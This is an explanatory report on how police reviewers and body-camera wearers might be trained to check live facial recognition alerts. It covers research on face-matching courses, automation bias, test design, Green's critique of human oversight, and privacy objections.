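The College of Policing has guidance on live facial recognition for forces in England and Wales. As it stood in May 2024, it required training materials that made sure staff understood five things:

- how to respond to an alert;
- what the technology can do;
- how processing biometric data may affect people;
- the relevant principles of human rights, data protection and equality law;
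- how the level of intrusion may affect the person concerned.

The College did not set a minimum length for the training or require a test or refresher. Its list of topics also omits comparing unfamiliar faces and resisting automation bias, although a force could teach both under the first two headings. Two forces could therefore follow the guidance and train their reviewers very differently, one with an hour of slides and the other with two days of practice on difficult pairs of faces.

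Phone searches fall outside this guidance. A body camera that searches everyone in view is closer to live facial recognition, so the five topics would be a natural starting point for training its reviewers and wearers. But the College wrote them for planned operations, in which a superintendent normally authorises the time and place and a commander on the ground oversees the response. An officer answering an ordinary call may have neither that authorisation nor a commander overseeing the response.

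The guidance also tells chief officers that their equality duty covers the deciding officer's role as well as the software. A force could act on this by testing its reviewers at the end of the course to see whether they make more mistakes with some groups' faces than with others.

### Users and specialist examiners

Police who search stored images usually work at a desk, and some forces reserve the job for particular staff. Under the Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, a trained user reviews the ranked matches and their similarity scores, then decides whether any is viable and whether to pass it to the investigating officer. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Investigative Searches* allows only trained "facial reviewers" to run searches, and they must first decide whether the picture is good enough. An officer with a phone, by contrast, takes the picture, judges the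 match and acts on it.

The courses available to users are short. The *Facial Identification Training (F.I.T.) Course Catalog* from Ideal Innovations, an American training company, lists a four-hour overview in which students try a couple of comparisons. A 16-hour introductory course covers the anatomy of the face, its features and a method for comparing them. The company says it designed this course to meet the minimum training requirement for using a facial recognition system. Neither course has prerequisites, but the most advanced ones require proof of earlier training.

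Sixteen hours of training is not enough to make someone a facial examiner. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidelines for the profession, distinguishes three jobs. Assessment is a quick comparison, such as a border guard checking a traveller against a passport photo. Review means checking the candidates returned by a search. Examination is a slow, formal comparison that may be used as evidence in court. Examiners compare the two faces feature by feature, noting similarities and differences in the ears, the nose and any scars or moles, and another examiner then verifies the conclusion.

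An officer who checks an alert in the street is doing an assessment, even if the force calls the result a "review". The specialist examiners in White and colleagues' experiment had far more training and experience than any short course provides. A force therefore can't assume its patrol officers will match them after two days of classroom training.

### American agencies that searched without training

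A course cannot help staff who use the software without taking it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2023 on seven law enforcement agencies that had used commercial and non-profit facial recognition services. All seven had begun without requiring any training in the technology, and their staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people who had used one of the services had completed the training, which the bureau recommended but did not require. The FBI said it intended to make training compulsory.

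The Welsh forces avoid this problem by withholding the app until an officer has finished the course. That is easy with an app that officers open themselves. With body cameras, a force would have to turn off alerts for every wearer who had not qualified and keep track of cameras that officers share.

In June 2024 Detroit reached a legal settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested over the stolen watches. The city agreed to train officers in the risks of facial recognition, including that it misidentifies people of colour more often. The settlement also requires police to have independent evidence before arresting someone identified by a facial recognition search, or by a witness who picked that person from a set of photographs put together directly after a search.

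The rule about witnesses addresses the mistake in Williams's case more directly than the training does. The detectives went ahead despite a written warning, so a lesson about error rates might not have stopped them. The new rule would have barred them from relying on the witness's choice alone, regardless of their training.

### Edmonton's reviewers

Edmonton's police appear to have published nothing about how long their reviewers' special training lasted, what it covered or whether the officers had to pass a test. Some reviewers may have learned to compare faces for the force's existing mugshot searches, but that is a guess. Axon hoped to learn from the trial what training reviewers need, which suggests that the company had no settled answer yet.

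If Edmonton switched on live alerts, the officers wearing the cameras would have to learn a task they had no chance to practise during the silent trial.

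## What should training teach, and does it work?

Most professional face-comparison courses that researchers have tested did not make people more accurate. Teaching people to look at particular features has helped a little, and choosing people with a talent for faces probably helps more. The most useful lessons for an officer who gets alerts on patrol may be to expect errors and to check a match by some means other than the pictures. Nobody appears to have tested such a course with police.

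### Do face-comparison courses work?

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested four courses that agencies in Australia, Finland and Britain gave their staff. People judged pairs of faces before and after a course, and the researchers compared their results with those of people who had taken other training.

| Course | Who took it | Comparison group | Result |
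|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | 30 | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 Australian government staff who compare faces at work | 42 | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 officers and civilian staff of a British police service | 20 | Small gain on a standard test, none on police casework |

The three-day course taught the slow, feature-by-feature method that specialist examiners use. Its trainees reached 93% on the standard test, which uses good photographs taken on the same day. On pairs like those in their own work, such as a mugshot beside a poor CCTV picture, they scored 72% and the comparison group 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor pictures may not hold enough detail for the method to help. If so, the method may help little with body-camera pictures, which are more like CCTV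 than studio photographs. The trainees took the final tests the day after the course, so even the small gain may not have lasted.

Ninety-three percent of the half-day trainees believed they had improved, compared with 31% of the comparison group. A course like this could do harm if it made officers trust their own judgement of faces more without making that judgement more accurate.

The researchers also read the materials of eleven courses. All taught facial anatomy, but fewer than half told trainees that matching strangers' faces is difficult, and only two cited studies of how often people get it wrong. The 16-hour American course described earlier falls between the half-day and three-day courses in length, so there is little reason to expect it to work much better.

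### Which features should people compare?

Researchers have also tried to identify what examiners look at and teach it to other people. Examiners' judgements of the ears and of marks such as moles and scars were the best guide to whether two pictures showed the same person, and novices undervalued both. Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) reported in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* that a short set of slides about ears and marks improved untrained people's accuracy by 6%, almost half the gap between novices and examiners.

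Carragher and colleagues gave the same slides to 46 people in Britain, while 44 others read slides about resolving conflicts. Most people finished the slides in under two minutes. Everyone judged pairs of faces in which a mask covered the lower half of one face. After the slides, the first group's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, and the other group's did not change significantly.

That is a good result for such a short lesson. But the researchers found no significant benefit from the training when they looked only at pairs of different people, which correspond to false alerts. The gain over the other group on their main measure was not statistically significant either. They did not test anyone again later, so it is not known whether the benefit lasts.

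*Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* (Megreya and Bindemann, 2018) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which rating the similarity of eleven features, one by one, helped people recognise true matches but not reject false ones. Lessons about features may therefore mainly help officers confirm that someone is the wanted person. In Megreya and Bindemann's own study, telling people to look at the eyebrows improved their accuracy, while telling them to look at the ears reduced it. Carragher and colleagues could not reproduce those results online, and suspect that people need pictures and explanations as well as an instruction.

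Officers on patrol rarely learn whether they were right to reject an alert, but training can tell them immediately whether each answer is correct. In the research that Carragher and colleagues summarise, this feedback produced a minor improvement, and only among those who had done worst. Working in pairs had a similar effect. Both are easy enough to include in a course, but neither would bring an average officer up to the standard of an examiner.

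### Choosing people who are good at it

Selection has better evidence from police officers than training does. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) drew on the whole Berlin police force of about 18,000 officers. Officers whom laboratory tests had identified as super-recognisers did better as a group at searching for faces in authentic police material, a very difficult task. Until then, the case for using such officers had rested on one study with few police images and mostly civilian participants.

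Super-recognisers are better at perceiving and matching faces as well as remembering them, and matching is the skill that a reviewer needs. In *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures*, 32 super-recognisers outperformed 32 people of ordinary ability at all three.

A force could give all applicants for reviewing jobs a face-matching test and hire those who score highest. But a warning about violence may still sway them. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* argues that the severity of a crime, or another expert's verdict, could influence super-recognisers as it does forensic scientists. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had tested this.

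### Letting trainees see the system fail

Even if training can't do much to improve how well officers compare faces, it might change how much they trust the facial recognition software. The best evidence comes from a study in which engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A diagnostic program raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against gauges and tank levels.

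In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 24 students that the diagnostic software could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two faults out of ten. When it later missed a fault in the main session, 18% of these students overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. The difference almost disappeared at the next missed fault, because the others had now seen a failure too.

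The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the software gave one, 74% of the students followed it, and having seen missed faults in training made no difference. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely while the alarm was silent. Trainee officers would therefore need to practise with both false alerts and cases where the camera misses a listed person, so that they learn to question alerts and to remember that a listed person may be present without one.

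Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, followed 88 students for longer. The software gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had already seen it fail followed the final diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the error, after an earlier failure | Followed the error, with no earlier failure |
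|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Nearly all of the difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. Among those who had seen 20, little difference remained, although these groups are too small to show that the protection had worn off. Students who had experienced an early failure still checked more of the gauges than the others throughout the two-hour session. An officer who saw false alerts on a course in January, then months of correct ones, could easily go back to trusting the camera.

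Checking did not always help, either. Of the 11 students who followed the final error, five had looked at all the information they needed to spot it, but most of those five seem not to have taken it in.

Dietrich Manzey, who worked on both experiments, also co-wrote a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with this, since seeing a failure made the error rarer but did not eliminate it. A force could reasonably include failures in its training and still plan for officers who follow false alerts.

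A patrol officer also has a harder task than the students. The students could use the gauges to show that the software was wrong, but an officer can study two similar faces at length and still not know whether they match. Seeing false alerts in training would probably not help officers tell faces apart, but it might make them more willing to ask for a name, which they could check the alert against, much as the students could use the gauges.

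No published experiment appears to have tried this with police officers and face alerts, but recent police research has looked at related questions. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) examines how the layout of an Italian police search screen affects its users. A review of eye-tracking research, *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, describes a 20-minute exercise in telling guns from harmless objects, with immediate feedback and pictures that became steadily harder. In a trial with 87 participants, those who did the exercise averaged 0.48 errors on the final test, compared with 1.34 for a group that practised on letters. That skill matters if a false "armed" flag makes an officer mistake a phone for a gun. However, the trial did not include such a flag, and seeing one might undo some of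 the benefit.

### What a wearer needs to know

A course for wearers could start with five facts, each of which should change what an officer does.

Officers have been told many times that an alert is only a lead, yet some have treated it as proof. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites a press investigation in which an officer called an unverified result a "100% match". Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* reports that, of the 23 American police departments whose records were detailed enough to judge, 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence. A trainer could use the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Officers could have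 seen that mistake without being good at comparing faces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts hers among at least nine wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by March 2026.

Most alerts may be false when few of the people in view are on the watchlist. Instead of a formula for working this out, officers need their own force's latest count of right and wrong alerts, with separate figures for the person a call is about and for bystanders.

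Poor light and a steep angle make a match weaker. Officers should practise on pictures from their own cameras, including some too poor to judge, and should be allowed to answer "can't tell". An officer who has to choose between "same" and "different" will sometimes make an identification from a picture that is too poor to support one.

Facial recognition makes more errors for some groups than for others. When the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it in its shops, federal regulators noted more false matches in areas where most residents were Black or Asian, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Trainers should use current figures for the software that officers carry. According to a University of Reading blog, a 2018 study found that errors were 40 times more common for darker-skinned women than for white men, but the leading algorithms now wrongly match non-white faces less than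 0.5% of the time. The 2018 study appears to have tested software that guesses a person's sex, so it is weak evidence about matching. A false-match rate of 0.5% would still be five times the limit that the College of Policing suggests for most live use.

An officer's confidence is a weak guide to whether their judgement is correct. Hua and colleagues found that when the volunteers in the time-pressure study judged faces alone, they were right 74% of the time when they answered "definitely" and 57% of the time when they said they were guessing. After seeing the software's answer, they chose "definitely" for 44% of pairs, up from 34%, so some of an officer's certainty about an alert may come from the alert itself.

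### What to do when an alert arrives

Officers under stress need a short routine. This one follows from the evidence in this and earlier sections, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Keep safe in ways that cost the other person little. Stepping back, keeping the person's hands in view and calling a colleague are sensible whether the alert is right or wrong. Drawing a weapon because of the alert alone is not. If it isn't safe to look at a screen, leave the alert unchecked and treat the person as unidentified.
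2. Compare the faces before reading the flag, where the display allows it, and settle on "same", "different" or "can't tell". Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers were swayed by criminal histories that the researchers had assigned at random.
3. Look for confirmation that doesn't depend on the face. Ask an open question about the person's name and date of birth, and compare the answer, the height and any tattoos with the record. Silence or nervousness confirms nothing.
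4. Record a rejection and the reason for it. An officer could simply say, "Not him, much too short," while the camera is running. Without such records, neither the officer nor the force finds out how often the camera is wrong.

If the camera shows the flag first or announces it aloud, the second step is impossible, and no amount of practice will restore it.

### Forty practice alerts

An on-screen exercise can show whether officers have learned to judge matches. Suppose each officer sees 40 simulated alerts, 20 true and 20 false, and accepts or rejects each one within ten seconds. The results below are invented.

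| Officer | True matches accepted | False matches rejected | Single accuracy score | Single score if 36 of the 40 alerts were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 31 of 40 (78%) | 72% |
| Eager | 19 of 20 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 31 of 40 (78%) | 92% |
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 90% |

The cautious and eager officers have the same accuracy score, but the eager one would wrongly identify eight people and the cautious one three. The last column shows a worse problem. If nearly all the alerts in a force's test were correct, an officer who accepted every alert would score 90% and easily beat the cautious officer. That officer might get a certificate without rejecting a single false alert. Scoring correct and false alerts separately would clearly show the officer's zero on false alerts.

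The choice of false alerts for practice matters as much as the scoring. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, searched good photographs of about 2,000 people for strangers whom commercial software would confuse, and showed the pairs to 801 untrained volunteers. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at lenient thresholds, but 21% at the strictest range tested, because the only strangers left were close lookalikes. They recognised 67% of the true matches. A force should therefore take its practice alerts from its own software, at the threshold its cameras use, because random pairs of strangers would be too easy and would inflate everyone's scores.

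The same figures give a minimum standard. At the strictest setting, an untrained volunteer would reject about 16 of the 20 false alerts and accept about 13 of the 20 true ones. If officers score 16 and 13 after a course, the course may have added nothing. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers had good pictures and no time limit, did not know what the software had decided, and saw more false pairs than true ones. A force would learn more by testing its own officers before and after the course, using two equally difficult sets of alerts, and by also testing a group who have not yet taken it. It should repeat the test after three and six months, which none of the studies above did.

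Twenty false alerts are enough to identify an officer who accepts everything, but too few to rank officers against each other. An officer who rejects 17 of the 20 might reject anywhere from about 64% to 95% over hundreds of false alerts. Pooling the results of 50 officers, with 1,000 false alerts between them, would give the force a much more precise estimate of its overall rejection rate.

Trainers should also tell officers that the even split is artificial. Some sessions could contain only two or three false alerts, since people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare.

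### Planting false alerts

A test at the end of a course shows what officers can do when they expect false alerts. To find out what they do later, a force could include false alerts in ordinary simulator sessions without telling officers how many. Ten alerts a month, about half of them false, would give each officer about 15 false alerts in three months. That is more than an officer would meet in a year on patrol in the earlier example with 50 cameras, where each wearer met about one false alert a month.

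Screen exercises don't show how an officer treats a person, so a force would also need a few acted scenes. For example, an actor opens a door, the camera alerts the officer to a resemblance to a man flagged as armed, and the actor reaches into his pocket for a phone. An assessor can note how the officer stands, whether they ask an open question before mentioning a name, and how long they take to drop a false match. Everyone would carry only training weapons. Acting out all 40 alerts would take days, so the matching exercises belong on a screen.

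On live patrol, a planted alert could endanger the person in front of the officer. Leaving out the danger flag would lower that risk, but the force would still be causing an officer to suspect someone on grounds it knew to be false. Planted alerts could also endanger officers, because once they knew that some alerts were tests, they might mistake a real warning for a test and relax.

### Which recommendations have been tested?

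| Recommendation | Nearest test | Status for body cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Teach ears and facial marks | Small overall gain among untrained volunteers, with none shown on false matches | Tested only in laboratories |
| Choose reviewers by a face test | Super-recognisers in the Berlin police did better on real police images | Tested with police, but not with live alerts |
| Show trainees false alerts | Engineering students followed fewer wrong diagnoses in one session | Inferred |
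| Practise telling guns from other objects | Fewer errors after 20 minutes of practice | Tested without face alerts |
| Compare faces before reading the flag | Invented criminal histories swayed volunteers, but the study did not test hiding them | Inferred |
| Teach how often alerts are false | No direct test found | Inferred |
| Ask for a name or date of birth | Wrongful arrests in which nobody sought independent evidence | Inferred |
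| Score true and false matches separately | Follows from the arithmetic | Needs no experiment |

Not every "inferred" recommendation is doubtful. Asking for a date of birth takes little effort and is very likely to expose a false match if the person answers truthfully. Showing trainees false alerts is riskier, because it would take up training time and the evidence for it comes from a spacecraft simulator.

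### What training cannot repair

Officers who learn to compare faces better also take longer to do it. In Carragher and colleagues' study, volunteers who had seen the slides about ears and facial marks spent 5.7 seconds on a typical pair of faces, up from 4.5, so an officer who can spare only two seconds can't use the lesson.

No one can compare facial features, such as ears, that the camera didn't capture. According to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), few researchers have studied how low resolution affects people's ability to recognise faces, and none has clearly defined the resolution below which recognition becomes unreliable. Trainers therefore can't yet tell officers which faces are too small to judge. A force could find its own working limit by including faces of different sizes in practice alerts, then set the software not to send alerts about faces smaller than its officers can judge reliably.

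The choice of software can matter more than the training course. The four products in Edakoth and colleagues' study were about equally accurate, yet volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some as from others. None of the courses that Towler and colleagues tested made nearly as large a difference. Before signing a contract, a force could run the 40 practice alerts with each supplier's software and buy the one whose mistakes its officers catch most often.

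## Is a human check enough to justify using the cameras?

A human check can stop some false alerts before they do harm, but a police force could avoid all of them by leaving face matching off. To justify the cameras, a force therefore has to show that correct alerts do more good than the mistakes that get past the check do harm. It also has to answer people who object even to correct alerts.

### The case for using them

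The main argument for using the cameras is officer safety. Suppose the man at the door in the earlier example really is the man in the photograph and has attacked officers before. An officer who knew this could step back and wait for a colleague, which might be safer for both of them. Edmonton's police had this use in mind.

Smith also wants the cameras to help find missing people, especially children and adults who may be unable to say who they are. This may be the cameras' best use. If a camera wrongly identifies a confused man as a missing person, the officer probably loses a few minutes helping someone who needed help anyway. Edmonton's watchlist, however, consisted of people with safety flags and people wanted for serious crimes.

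Supporters add that a person can consider facts that the software can't. An officer can see that a man flagged as violent is holding a baby or is the one who called for help. Seacrest and Snider describe a case from Santa Monica, California, in which police sent a drone after a report of a man brandishing a weapon. The video at first seemed to show a gun, but a closer look revealed a cigarette lighter, and the police changed their tactics. But the people watching the video had time and distance, which an officer in a doorway may not have.

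Everyone making this case has an interest in it or a background close to policing. Axon was turning to subscription software for new revenue when NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) pointed out that real-time face matching could help sell it. Snider is a retired New York police officer, and police leaders are responsible for their officers' safety. Their arguments may still be right, but none of them has published a measurement of the benefit on body cameras. The Edmonton Police Service planned to evaluate the safety benefits only after its trial. Smith himself says the benefits must outweigh the costs and risks, and that has not yet been shown.

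### Green's argument

Green accepts that algorithms can sometimes improve government decisions. His objection is to using a human check as the reason for allowing them. The argument runs as follows:

1. People often can't do the oversight that policies assign to them.
2. Policies that depend on this oversight make flawed systems seem acceptable and shift the blame for mistakes to front-line staff.
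3. An agency should therefore justify a system, and show that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

Green bases his claim that people can't do the job on research about judges, welfare staff and police. He cites the London trials, where officers judged about three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. The results described earlier support him, although the officers probably caught some false alerts too, so the check was poor but better than nothing. Green also acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare tool.

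Green also objects that agencies buy software because it does something better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. This objection is strong when people only compare pictures, as in the face-matching experiments, where the software was far more accurate than the volunteers. It is weaker when an officer can check an identity in another way, such as by asking for a date of birth, because the answer is evidence the software never had.

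The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Of Green's 41 policies, 20 restrict only decisions made "solely" by software, so an agency could comply by having someone click a button. Another 14 emphasise human discretion. His example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, because they remained free to disagree with it. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green considers this circular, because the program can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

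Axon's promise to treat every match as only a lead raises the same difficulty. A lead can be useful by telling police whom to investigate, as long as they can gather other evidence before acting. They can do that with a wanted man, whose identity they can check before arresting him, but not with a danger warning, which is meant to change what an officer does immediately.

Officials in Green's examples rely on human discretion to defend a system, but the examples don't show how often they would have rejected the system without that defence. Courts don't always accept the defence, as the Bridges judgment in Britain showed.

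Green's evidence on blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. All three companies behind the facial recognition system then blamed the people who had used it. The police chief told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

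A defender of the chief could correctly point out that the detectives ignored a written warning, and Green agrees that they could have investigated more thoroughly. But holding the detectives responsible doesn't excuse the people who gave them the system. With body cameras, the blame could fall even more heavily on the officer, because the video would show the officer acting on a false match but not the meeting at which someone chose the threshold.

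In 2018, a coalition of civil rights groups suggested in Upturn's *Letter to Axon's AI Ethics Board* that Axon, the manufacturer, could also refuse to sell a feature to any force without enforceable safeguards that the affected communities supported. According to Axon's AI ethics board, the company's position in early meetings was that it could not, and should not, dictate its customers' policies. The board disagreed and wanted products that were hard to misuse and easy to audit.

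### Can a force prove that the check works first?

One objection to Green's proposal is that some evidence comes only from using a system. Green would address this by testing in stages. Researchers would first study how members of the public use the algorithm in a laboratory, then how practitioners use it there. An agency would adopt it only if the results were good, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. For body cameras, the practice alerts and acted scenes described earlier could provide much of this evidence without putting anyone at risk on a real call. Testing would delay any benefits of the cameras, but the size of those benefits is not yet known.

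Green also wants the public, or a body accountable to it, to approve the agency's report. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must explain a surveillance technology in a public report and get the city council's approval before using it. But most residents rarely deal with the police and could approve cameras whose mistakes fall mainly on other people. The coalition made a related complaint about Axon's ethics board, saying the board would lack legitimacy unless it gave priority to people in the most heavily policed communities.

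Green would give an algorithm a larger role when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Comparing two faces needs little discretion, but deciding how to treat the person at the door needs a lot. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, he would let a trustworthy algorithm help only as far as rigorous research showed a benefit, and he would exclude an untrustworthy one. Without published error rates for body cameras, a force can't show that its system is trustworthy.

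Green favours banning police facial recognition outright. A reader can accept his procedure without accepting the ban, but a police force can't cite him as someone who would approve its cameras once the reviewers passed a test.

### Officers make mistakes without software too

Real officers misremember faces, rely on vague descriptions and act on hunches, though critics of facial recognition can seem to compare it with a perfect officer. In January 2020, according to Seacrest and Snider, a New Orleans officer watching street cameras from a mile away decided that Michael Celestine, 25, looked suspicious. He had stepped outside a friend's house to smoke a cigarette. Police chased him, shocked him with a Taser and arrested him, and he spent more than a year in custody before the charges were dismissed. His story appears in their paper under the heading "When the camera gets it wrong", although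 it was the officer who judged him suspicious.

The useful comparison is between the number of people police wrongly stop with the cameras and without them. Suppose that without the cameras, officers in one city mistake 40 people a year for someone who is wanted. If face matching prevented 20 of these mistakes and caused 15 new ones, the total would fall to 35. If it prevented only five and still caused 15, the total would rise to 50.

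The second result seems more likely with the cameras tested in Edmonton. They were designed to alert officers only to resemblances, and the absence of an alert can have several explanations, so they would rarely give officers reason to drop a mistaken suspicion. They would also search for thousands of faces, more than any officer could memorise, and so cast suspicion on people whom an officer would have ignored. A force could test this by assigning face matching to some shifts at random and comparing the number of mistaken stops on shifts with and without it. This trial would use live alerts, so it should come after the laboratory tests.

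### Objections that better oversight could answer

Barry Friedman, the former chair of Axon's ethics board, told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea," but he expects it to come with transparency and accountability. He wants a clear indication of the benefits, rigorous scientific testing and a debate among local legislators, and he wants Axon to disclose its evaluations. He thinks neither the police nor a vendor should make the decision alone.

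A force could meet all of these conditions, but Edmonton's trial met few of them. It could show little about safety, and no results appear to have been published. The police commission and an internal committee were to decide whether to continue testing, which is not the same as a debate among elected legislators.

Better oversight could also reduce false alerts, remove old danger flags and reveal whether reviewers make more mistakes with some groups' faces. But Friedman's board treated accuracy as only a precondition. According to TriplePundit, the board had begun to discuss whether face matching on body cameras could ever be ethically justifiable, and left the question open.

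### Objections that remain when every match is right

A woman with an outstanding warrant for an unpaid fine might want to report an assault. When she approaches an officer, the camera checks her face against a watch list, and a careful reviewer correctly confirms who she is. If she had expected this, she might not have come forward. She would probably not have been on Edmonton's list, but she could be on a longer one.

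Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argues that people may avoid the police, public places and events if they think a camera could identify them. It cites research by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. The number of people who would be deterred is unknown, but a more accurate reviewer would not reassure them.

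The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the loss of anonymity itself. It warns that the cameras could instantly identify anyone who crosses an officer's path, including people at a lawful protest, and link them to other personal information. It wants communities to ban police use of facial recognition, or at least keep it off body cameras.

That warning goes further than Edmonton's test, because the system there looked only for people on the watchlist. But a force can add people to a watchlist without changing the cameras, and London's phone app already searches about a million custody images. A reviewer who accepts or rejects individual matches can't address EFF's objection, but a law limiting who may be listed would address part of it.

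Seacrest and Snider share some of this concern, although they support the technology and favour experiments over total bans. They would limit facial recognition at protests and require reasonable suspicion, "if not a warrant", for any use of it on body-camera video. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out the most prominent trial of the technology, in Edmonton, where police scanned bystanders at calls without reasonable suspicion about each person.

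The coalition of civil rights groups went further and asked Axon's board to call real-time face matching on body cameras "categorically unethical", according to Biometric Update's *Police body camera maker Axon weighs implementation of real-time facial recognition*. Many communities had welcomed body cameras as a way to monitor the police, and the coalition objected to turning them into a tool for surveilling residents.

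### Four ways to check a match

If a force uses face matching, the design of the human check determines which mistakes the check can catch. The table compares four designs with leaving face matching off. A force could also combine the designs.

| Design | What it can catch | What it misses | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer checks | Errors that a name, height or age reveals | The officer's reaction before checking | No wait for a reviewer, but it distracts the officer |
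| A remote reviewer checks before any alert | Visible mismatches, before they affect the officer | Convincing lookalikes and outdated flags | Perhaps 30 seconds, plus staff for every shift |
| Two reviewers check independently | Some lookalikes that one person would accept | Lookalikes that fool both | About twice the staff, and more true matches lost |
| No action on a match without other evidence | Most wrong identities, before an arrest or search | The officer's first reaction and the questioning | A few minutes of questions |
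| No face matching | Every false alert | Mistakes officers make unaided | No warnings or matches from the camera |

In the earlier example based on the Maryland volunteers, one reviewer who saw 100 alerts accepted about 50 true matches and seven or eight false ones. Requiring a second, independent reviewer to agree would cut the false matches to about two, but also the true ones to 36. In practice the second reviewer would probably help less, because a lookalike who fools one person is more likely to fool another.

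Now suppose that one reviewer checks the alerts and officers then have to find other evidence, such as a date of birth. If the evidence requirement exposed nine in ten of the remaining false matches and lost one in ten of the true ones (both rates are invented), officers would act on about 45 true matches and fewer than one false one. They would still question seven or eight people because of a false match, but would arrest or search very few of them.

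For finding wanted people, a remote reviewer and a rule requiring other evidence therefore look better than two people comparing the same pictures. EU law will generally require two people to confirm a match, but a force could add the evidence rule. A danger warning still needs a check before the alert is sent, and the officer has to wait for that check.

Remote review also needs enough people. Ottawa police plan to have several trained analysts independently review possible matches from a new system that uses booking photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026). Five analysts will have access to the system, which will cost about 1.26 million Canadian dollars to implement and maintain over five years. That figure appears to leave out the analysts' pay.

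Ottawa's five-person team could barely staff one desk around the clock to review live alerts. Five people working 40 hours a week provide 200 hours before holidays and sick leave, and one desk takes 168. Keeping two independent reviewers on duty would take 336. This isn't a problem for Ottawa's planned use, because analysts helping with an investigation don't have an officer in the field waiting for an answer.

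### Cameras without face matching

Ottawa's police board approved body cameras at the same meeting in June 2026. The force states in its list of risks that it will not use facial recognition or biometric identification with the cameras, though its contract for the Axon cameras includes other AI features. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who are testing Axon software that drafts reports from body-camera audio, also say they will not use the company's facial recognition, according to Western Standard's *RCMP testing AI-drafted reports taken from body cam audio*.

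A bill introduced in the US Congress in November 2024 would have made this the rule for federal officers and for state and local forces that receive certain federal grants. It covered any body camera footage, so police could not have avoided the rule by searching the video later.

Leaving face matching off the cameras removes their false alerts and largely meets EFF's minimum demand. Police could still search a suspect's picture at a desk, where a mistake doesn't alarm an officer at someone's door. But an officer who meets a dangerous stranger gets no warning from the camera, though a dispatcher or a name check may still provide one.
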